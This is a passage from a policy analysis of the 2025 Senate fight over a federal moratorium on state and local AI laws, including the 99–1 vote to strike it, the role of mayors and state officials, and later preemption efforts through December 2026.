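The joint letter was dated June 26, and the Senate changed the text again the next day. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, acknowledged that the new version addressed nearly all the problems it had found with BEAD funding, but it remained concerned about a phrase describing the $500 million as "in addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program". Arnold and Bullock still considered their objections relevant to the June 30 text. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that day that Cantwell still thought all $42.45 billion could be at risk and that Cruz still denied it. By then the danger to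 existing funds was probably much smaller, especially for states that refused the new money.

Even on Cruz's reading, the choice belonged to the states, and it is unclear how far a state's choice would have bound its cities. Subsection (q) covered any state "or political subdivision thereof to which amounts made available under this section are obligated". If "to which" refers to the state, the ban would have applied even to a city that received no money.

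## The Senate's 99–1 vote and what it settled

By June 27, when the parliamentarian cleared Cruz's latest revision, opponents of the moratorium were close to having the votes to remove it. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that day that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats wanted it removed, so an amendment to strike it would pass if a few of the 53 Republicans joined them. Josh Hawley of Missouri had vowed to remove it on a podcast hosted by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The loudest Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), and Cruz tried to win her over.

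### The five-year compromise

Cruz and Blackburn reached a deal over the weekend of June 28. Their amendment, No. 2602, cut the moratorium from ten years to five and applied it only to governments that accepted any of the new $500 million in broadband money (Congressional Record, 2025). It also listed kinds of generally applicable law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

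Blackburn cared about voice and likeness because of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's country music industry had championed the act. Cities got less from the deal because the list left out rent-setting software and the AI that a city buys for its own departments. Local rules on those subjects would still have depended on the general wording of the exceptions.

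Even the laws on the list had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and the amendment did not define that phrase. Axios reported that advocacy groups called this a loophole through which Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists. They had a good case, because the ELVIS Act responds to AI voice cloning, and a company sued under it could have argued that its burden fell disproportionately on AI.

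In a June 30 letter to senators, Calemine (2025), who directs government affairs for the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, pointed out that the phrase also applied to common law, which judges develop case by case. A person suing an AI company for negligence or invasion of privacy might have lost because the claim burdened the company too much. Calemine called the amendment "dangerously worse than the original version" for this reason. The amendment's text supports the objection, though Calemine doesn't mention that the moratorium would have applied only to governments that accepted the new money.

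Blackburn pulled out of the deal that night. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*, she warned that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her own Kids Online Safety Act.

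### Amendment 2814

Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already proposed Amendment No. 2763 to strike the moratorium. After the deal collapsed, Cantwell joined Blackburn in offering another, No. 2814. Its operative text, "Strike section 40012," removed the $500 million along with the moratorium.

Accounts of the amendment differ slightly on its sponsors and the time of the vote. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as a third sponsor and puts the vote at around 4:30 a.m. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, adds Markey as a fourth. According to the Congressional Record, Blackburn offered the amendment only for herself and Cantwell. The log in the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) shows Cruz speaking at 4:04 a.m., voting under way at 4:09 and the result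 at 4:24. The Congressional Record prints the vote, No. 363, under June 30 because the Senate had been in session continuously since Monday morning.

Cruz spoke first. He said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", that it would have passed easily, and that "outside interests" had opposed it. He named China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles, a teachers' union leader and Zohran Mamdani, who had just won the Democratic primary for mayor of New York. Then he withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

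The Senate recorded a 99–1 tally because Blackburn asked for a roll call. A voice vote would have left no record of how each senator voted. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

### What the 99 votes measured

Loesel (2025) took the 99–1 vote at face value in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* and concluded that a similar proposal would be "dead on arrival" as a separate bill. But the Senate had been much more evenly divided a few hours earlier.

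After Blackburn withdrew, the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, in a post quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. If all 47 Democrats had joined those three, the vote would have been tied at 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. The Senate rejected a school voucher amendment that way the same night. Cruz told Munhoz that "the night is young". Cruz could still have won if he had lost no other Republicans, or had found a Democrat to make up for losing one more. Mike Davis, a conservative activist campaigning against the moratorium, wrote that there were more than three Republican votes against it.

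Once Cruz had lost, his allies had nothing to gain by voting with him, because they would have gone on record against state child-safety laws for a provision that its own sponsor had given up. The wider bill was also in danger, which gave Republican leaders a strong reason to avoid a dispute about AI. The Senate passed it around noon by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the pause had been a top priority for Microsoft and Meta and had the support of the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. Some senators who supported the pause on Monday probably still did when they voted to remove it at about four o'clock on Tuesday morning.

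Tillis's vote is also weak evidence of opinion. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, note that he opposed the budget bill as a whole. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* instead attributes his vote to a principle of opposing every amendment. That is doubtful, because earlier that night he had supported a motion to let an amendment on teachers' tax deductions go forward. He did not speak about AI before the vote.

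The Senate never voted on the five-year version. Cruz may have been right that it would have passed with Blackburn's support. If so, slightly different wording on "undue burden" might have produced a moratorium. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also thought that, until a few hours before the vote, the provision might have survived.

### How much did the mayors matter?

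Two of the fullest accounts of the defeat do not mention mayors. Axios credited governors, state legislators, attorneys general, conservative pundits, religious organizations, unions and more than 100 consumer and child advocacy groups. The Associated Press article *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) gave most of the credit to conservatives. Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium and had no obvious reason to flatter its opponents, said that Republican hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor".

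Most Democrats already opposed the moratorium, so the outcome depended on who could persuade a few Republicans, and Republican state officials were well placed to do it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the provision. Blackburn cites those governors and 37 state attorneys general in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. Cantwell's statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, cites 40 attorneys general.

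Cantwell and Blackburn also had direct contact with state officials, holding an online roundtable on June 18 with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Before the vote, Blackburn told the Senate she regretted that the two sides had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. She did not mention mayors or cities. More than 260 state lawmakers had signed a letter against the moratorium, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*.

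The influence of child-safety campaigners is harder to assess. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames an AI chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers the week before the vote, warning that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Blackburn gave similar reasons for her vote, but she had sponsored a children's online safety bill, so the letter may only have strengthened a view she already held. The same is true to some extent of what the governors and attorneys general wrote, because Blackburn had a Tennessee law to defend regardless.

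The evidence for the joint letter is weaker than for any of these. The letter was dated June 26, five days before the vote. By then Hawley had made his promise and Blackburn had held her roundtable, and senators were discussing an amendment to strike the moratorium that same day. Cruz changed the broadband condition on June 27, the day after the letter's date, but according to Cantwell, the parliamentarian had already asked him for a rewrite on the night of June 25.

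Cruz's mention of Karen Bass doesn't help the mayors' case much. He listed opponents whom Republican senators would be glad to defy and, as Brown and O'Brien point out, omitted the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him.

NASCIO (2025), the state technology officers' association and one of the letter's six signatories, later suggested that the letter had worked. On November 26, it wrote to the four congressional leaders about a new attempt at preemption, recalled the coalition's arguments against the moratorium, and added, "Congress agreed and the language was withdrawn." NASCIO was lobbying the same leaders again, so it had good reason to remind them of a success. Congress did what the coalition had asked, but that does not show that it acted because of the coalition. The quoted sentence is also imprecise, since Cruz withdrew the compromise and the Senate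 struck the moratorium.

A statement from a Republican senator or aide that local officials had changed a vote would be better evidence. Individual mayors may have called their senators, and the press could easily have missed it. Based on the public evidence, though, the moratorium would probably have failed even without the joint letter.

### Preemption after the vote

The six signatories had also asked Congress to oppose any future preemption of state and local AI rules, but the vote gave them no assurance of that. Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work on "a new federal framework", and Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep pursuing preemption. Even some critics of the moratorium were open to preemption. A representative of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that there might have been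 a role for it if Congress had first written a good federal standard.

#### The defense bill

By November 2025, the Senate was considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. As with the budget bill, preemption could then pass as part of a much larger package. In *NLC Voices Opposition to Preemption on AI Regulation in Upcoming NDAA Bill* (2025), the National League of Cities replied that local leaders must be able to decide how far to embrace AI "and the data centers that support them". It warned that preemption would make communities less willing to try AI in their own services.

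That was a better argument for cities than most they had used in June, because it linked enthusiasm for AI to authority over it, which the joint letter had not done. But NLC gave no example of a city that had held back for fear of preemption.

NASCIO's November letter dealt with child safety because supporters were presenting the new proposal as a way to protect children online. NASCIO pointed out that 45 states already had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material, and asked the leaders to reject preemption in the defense bill "or any other legislative vehicle". The White House was still urging Congress to preempt state laws the following year.

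#### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also threatened to restrict broadband grants and other federal funding to states with AI laws. The White House said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

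The threat to broadband money resembled Cruz's plan, but this time Congress had not voted on it. In June, the signatories of the joint letter had objected to putting such a condition on any federal funds. Later in December, five associations published a joint statement asking Trump to reconsider: USCM, NLC, NASCIO and the Council of State Governments, which had all signed the June letter, and the National Conference of State Legislatures, which had not. NACo and the city and county managers' association did not sign the December statement, but this doesn't prove that either had changed its policy.

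The five associations complained that the order created "uncertainty around federal funding" and could lead to costly lawsuits. They proposed an Intergovernmental AI Working Group to find areas "where state innovation can inform national policy" and offered to help build a "strong, unified framework". In June, USCM and its allies had asked Congress to oppose preemption altogether. By December they were asking for a part in writing national policy, a request that is easier to reconcile with a federal law that displaces some local rules.

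The order seems to have had little direct effect in its first six months. In June 2026, ABC News reported no sign that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money from one. State lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and Republicans were among the sponsors.

#### The three-year proposal

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the original moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would have required audits of leading AI companies twice a year. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption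 of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and leading Republicans also criticized it.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for the state laws it displaced, and its preemption covered laws on the development of AI, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains. Cities mostly regulate how people use AI, so an ordinance on rent-setting software or a department's purchases would probably have been safer under the draft than under the moratorium, though a court might have had to decide where development ends and use begins. Read literally, the joint letter would still have called on Congress to oppose the draft.

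USCM's members returned to the subject that month at their annual meeting in Long Beach, California. The U.S. Conference of Mayors announced that the Technology and Innovation committee, led by Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones of San Antonio, had sent the full Conference four resolutions on "local authority and consumer protections in emerging technologies and telecommunications". The announcement does not mention preemption or the Obernolte–Trahan draft, but the committee discussed how cities could regulate AI while adopting it. At the same meeting, the Environment committee shared model ordinances to help cities manage data centers' use of energy and water. These ordinances gave mayors something more specific to defend than the joint letter's general claim of authority.

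#### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026. At a conference in Washington on December 1, panelists argued over another three-year preemption, in a proposed Frontier AI Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

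Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard. He pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Alan Butler, the director of the privacy group EPIC, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and displace state law only where it directly conflicts with federal law. Of the three proposals, Butler's would leave the most room for city ordinances. The panel had a state legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate, but nobody from local government.

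Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterm elections did not resolve the dispute. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard.
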